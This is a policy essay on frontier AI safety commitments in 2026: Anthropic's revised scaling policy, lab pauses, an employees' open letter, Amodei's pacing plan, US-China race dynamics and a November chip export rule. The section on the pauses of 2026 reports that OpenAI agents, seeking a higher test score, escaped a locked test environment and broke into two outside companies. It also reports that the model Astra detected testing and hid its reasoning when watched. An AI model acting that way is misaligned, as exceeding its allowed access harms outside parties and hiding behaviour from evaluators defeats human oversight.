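Anthropic used to promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, five days after India announced the New Delhi commitments, which Anthropic had joined.

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the danger to society depends on every developer. It says that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME, in a remark that Semafor repeated, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

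Some promises in the February policy still depend on competitors. The two promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic roughly defines as those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
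| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these covers a close race in which one competitor has weak safeguards, which may be the most likely case. In such a race, Anthropic would not be bound by any promise to delay.

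The second promise gives an unusually direct reason to include every leading developer in an agreement, because a single careless company near the frontier, whether in Hangzhou or California, would release Anthropic from the promise. Anthropic also wants "strong evidence" of what its competitors are doing, and the Seoul text provides none because nobody inspects the signatories.

An agreement that developers trusted could also save them money on security. Anthropic recommends that developers protect their most advanced models against the strongest attackers who are outside a credible safety regime, so members of such a regime would not have to guard against theft by one another.

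Anthropic's main American rivals, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, had all made the same promises at Seoul. If those promises had reassured Anthropic, it would have had less reason to fear that a pause would leave AI development to careless companies. But Anthropic refers to other developers in general, so it may also have meant the Chinese developers that never signed.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed slow government action and the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold, as well as competition. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a company working alone. The research organisation RAND has described one level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers,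 as "currently not possible". A binding deal with rivals would have solved only some of these problems.

Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused but others did not, had "not yet arisen". The change is therefore evidence of the pressure Anthropic expected, not that a rival had already made it skip a safeguard. Anthropic still plans to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever others do, because it found their cost reasonable. Competitive pressure seems to matter most for precautions that could make a company fall behind its rivals. By July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, and the policy still had an appendix on competitors.

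OpenAI had made a similar change earlier, updating its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). The Seoul Commitments make no exception for a rival's bad behaviour, but they let a company change its approach if it publicly explains why, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

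### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

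Rodriguez gives a different reason why OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks: its new model, Astra, had turned out to be extremely good at hacking. Either way, OpenAI paused because of its own systems. A company that has just lost control of its agents has good reason to stop regardless of what its competitors have signed.

There is less evidence about Anthropic's pause, but it suggests something similar. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that the company had experienced similar but less severe incidents, and that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. This suggests that an accident at one company can make another more careful, which no summit text has clearly done.

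The Seoul summit might still have helped indirectly, by making it normal for a developer to decide in advance when it would stop. But this explanation is least convincing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had safety frameworks before Seoul.

OpenAI's release of Astra is a harder test than its pause, because a developer gives up the most by waiting when a product is ready to sell. Rodriguez reports that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning after being told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

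Rodriguez blames competition, since every week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. That is her interpretation, and OpenAI may instead have judged the remaining risk acceptable, as the Seoul text allows. But if the Seoul promises had eased the pressure on OpenAI, this was a good opportunity for it to wait.

### The employees' letter

A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, staff at the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 of them signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, which could make progress too fast for anyone to understand or control.

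*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints a letter in which frontier lab employees wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing all frontier AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

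All four companies in Nolan's headline, counting DeepMind with Google, had signed the Seoul Commitments two years earlier. The employees who signed the open letter still thought the world "lacks" such tools, so they evidently did not regard the Commitments as one. They are not a random sample of their companies' staff, but they are well placed to know what happens when a safety concern conflicts with a release date. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which was easy to do because it bound nobody.

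### Amodei's plan

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind because AI had begun to help build its own successors, and because a more capable swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

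His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it does what it claims.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The second is legally difficult because competition law may stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Amodei wants a waiver to allow such agreements. This limits what the summits can achieve, since even developers that wanted to promise a joint delay in Geneva might need their governments' permission.

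The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI endorsed the essay within 48 hours. Altman said OpenAI had spent weeks discussing the need to pace frontier AI development, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These leaders could all want a slowdown and still be unable to start one, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company has an obvious interest in a rule that slows everyone down. Still, the step Anthropic took alone did not restrict its rivals, so it is a poor example of a company trying to hold others back.

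In November, Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also outlined principles for legislation, including testing, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. A law would answer some of Karpf's criticism because legislators would set the rules, though Anthropic would still have helped to write them.

Amodei also believes that companies can improve one another without an agreement. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. As another example, Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of its own.

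This kind of competition could make some precautions commercially worthwhile, although Amodei is not a neutral judge of his own strategy. It seems to work best for measures that are fairly easy to adopt. If it worked as well for a long pause, Anthropic would have had less reason to drop its promise to make one.

### How Washington and Beijing describe the race

American officials tend to treat the lead over China as a form of safety. The New Indian Express reports that Scott Bessent called the lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models and said that if China were ahead, "nothing else would matter". If that were true, almost no precaution would be worth a delay. The newspaper's columnist cites a model of the race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which agreement becomes harder as the winner's advantage grows.

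Anthropic raised the same concern after the Paris summit, when it asked for the next summit to make "the need for democracies to keep the lead" a central feature, along with the risks of AI. A host that followed this advice would find it hard to persuade Chinese developers that the summit was meant to protect them too.

Chinese officials say the United States is creating the pressure. After Amodei's September essay, China's foreign ministry said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The state-run Global Times called his proposals a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had asked for China's cooperation while wanting to restrict its access to chips, so the complaint was predictable. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, was more conciliatory and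 said that week that the need for cooperation was growing.

These are the views of officials and state media, and a Chinese developer may see things differently. Moonshot may be as likely to lose users to Alibaba as to Anthropic, and if so, a promise from American companies would do little to ease the competitive pressure on it.

China's government may also care less about building the most advanced models first than Americans suppose. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese policymakers mainly want to use AI throughout the economy, in areas such as manufacturing and health care. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about building artificial general intelligence. But if Chan is right about policymakers, the government could accept limits on the most advanced models without giving up its main aim.

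### The size of the American lead

How much time American developers could spend on safety depends partly on how far ahead they are. Chan said in April 2026 that the best Chinese models trailed by "several months or more". ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the gap at about six to seven months, or 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow American work.

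ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers' position behind American ones to cycling, where a rider close behind the leader faces less wind. Chinese developers can train on the answers of American models (distillation), adopt methods that Americans have already shown to work, read published research, or benefit from stolen secrets. By these estimates, following gains them about seven months.

Estimates of the American lead in months measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. The lead varies with the test, so a Chinese model might be eight months behind at mathematics and three at hacking. Comparisons of public models also leave out models that developers are using privately. The estimates are good enough to show that the lead is shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain, but too imprecise to determine exactly how long a delay would be safe.

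If American developers worked at half speed for a year, they would make six months of normal progress while Chinese developers, at an unchanged pace, made twelve. An American lead of six and a half months would shrink to about two weeks.

ChinaTalk thinks this overstates the danger, because Chinese developers would also slow down if they had less to follow. If American companies held each new model back for six more months of testing, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. Limits on computing power would shrink the United States' lead, but probably not eliminate it. Each improvement takes several times more computing power than the last, so losing a large share of that power slows progress less than one might expect. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones.

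If this is right, the United States could require more testing at home before China had agreed to anything. That weakens one argument for inviting Chinese developers to summits, that Americans can't be careful unless Chinese developers are too. The danger from Chinese models would remain. Chan notes that CAISI, the US government's testing body, and others have found the safeguards on these models easier to bypass.

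### The November chip rule

The United States also tries to protect its lead by controlling access to advanced chips. Its rules already restricted sales to Chinese companies, but those companies could often rent the same computing power from data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power was not subject to its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

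The department changed its policy on 16 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the limit applies across linked sites, so a customer can't avoid it by dividing its work among them. Companies have 90 days to get licences for existing arrangements.

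The limit is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). American companies are installing AI chips by the hundred thousand, so a Chinese developer could still rent enough computing power for many experiments but not enough to compete at that scale. Officials will consider licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), so they could approve some larger deals.

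The rule affects several countries that take part in the summits. Suppliers now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although American companies that report on their use are exempt, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The department thinks these countries present a higher risk that chips will end up elsewhere. The rule covers Singapore even though it belongs to one of Washington's closest groups and had signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States only the day before.

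Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule. Bessent has also led the talks with Beijing about reporting AI incidents, and he evidently sees no conflict between the rule and the talks.

Lawyers expected the rule to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China had already accused the United States of trying to suppress Chinese companies and build a "monopoly", but Xi did not cancel the meeting. Ng reports that Xi spoke of managing differences and that he greeted Trump at the airport, the first time he had greeted a foreign leader there since taking power in 2012.

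Chip controls have therefore not prevented modest agreements on safety. But Beijing had other reasons to stay friendly, including a trade truce that runs only until 10 January 2027. Beijing would probably be less forgiving if Washington asked Chinese developers to delay their models while cutting off their computing power.

### Whether controls buy time or harden the race

Supporters of export controls argue that a longer lead gives American developers time to be careful. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have world-class talent and that a shortage of computing power holds them back. It says they have stayed close by exploiting gaps in the controls, so closing those gaps should widen the American lead.

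A wider lead over China would not necessarily make anyone slow down, because export controls could remove Anthropic's Chinese competition and still leave it under as much pressure from American rivals. Anthropic's promise to delay while it is in the lead applies only when no competitor is close to matching it, and OpenAI and Google can buy as many chips as they can afford. Its other promise to delay would still apply only if any American rivals that were close had strong safeguards.

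Any time gained through export controls may also run out. Chan told Congress that the controls have slowed China's AI development in the near term but may speed up its chip industry in the longer run. Chinese companies made nearly 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% of the market before 2023. According to The Straits Times, Bessent told CNBC that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the H200 chips they can still buy under licence because they were trying to build up their own industry. He thought China was many years behind. If it catches up sooner, Washington will have less to offer in exchange for a promise of restraint.

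The New Indian Express columnist thinks the controls address the wrong problem. In the Leuven race model, the country that is behind stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when it is short of chips. That favours sharing accident evidence with Beijing. A two-player model can't settle the question, but the Hugging Face attack did more to change minds in California than any shortage of chips.

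Two governments that both wanted to slow AI development would still have to check on each other. The 1963 test ban did not cover underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. The columnist points out that a data centre training a more powerful model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

The November rule might help a little here. It requires suppliers to find out whom a foreign data centre serves and to treat missing information as a warning sign. The resulting records could show who was renting enough computing power to train a large model. But the United States wants the records so it can find Chinese customers. An agreement that China could trust would need similar records of what American developers do in their own data centres.
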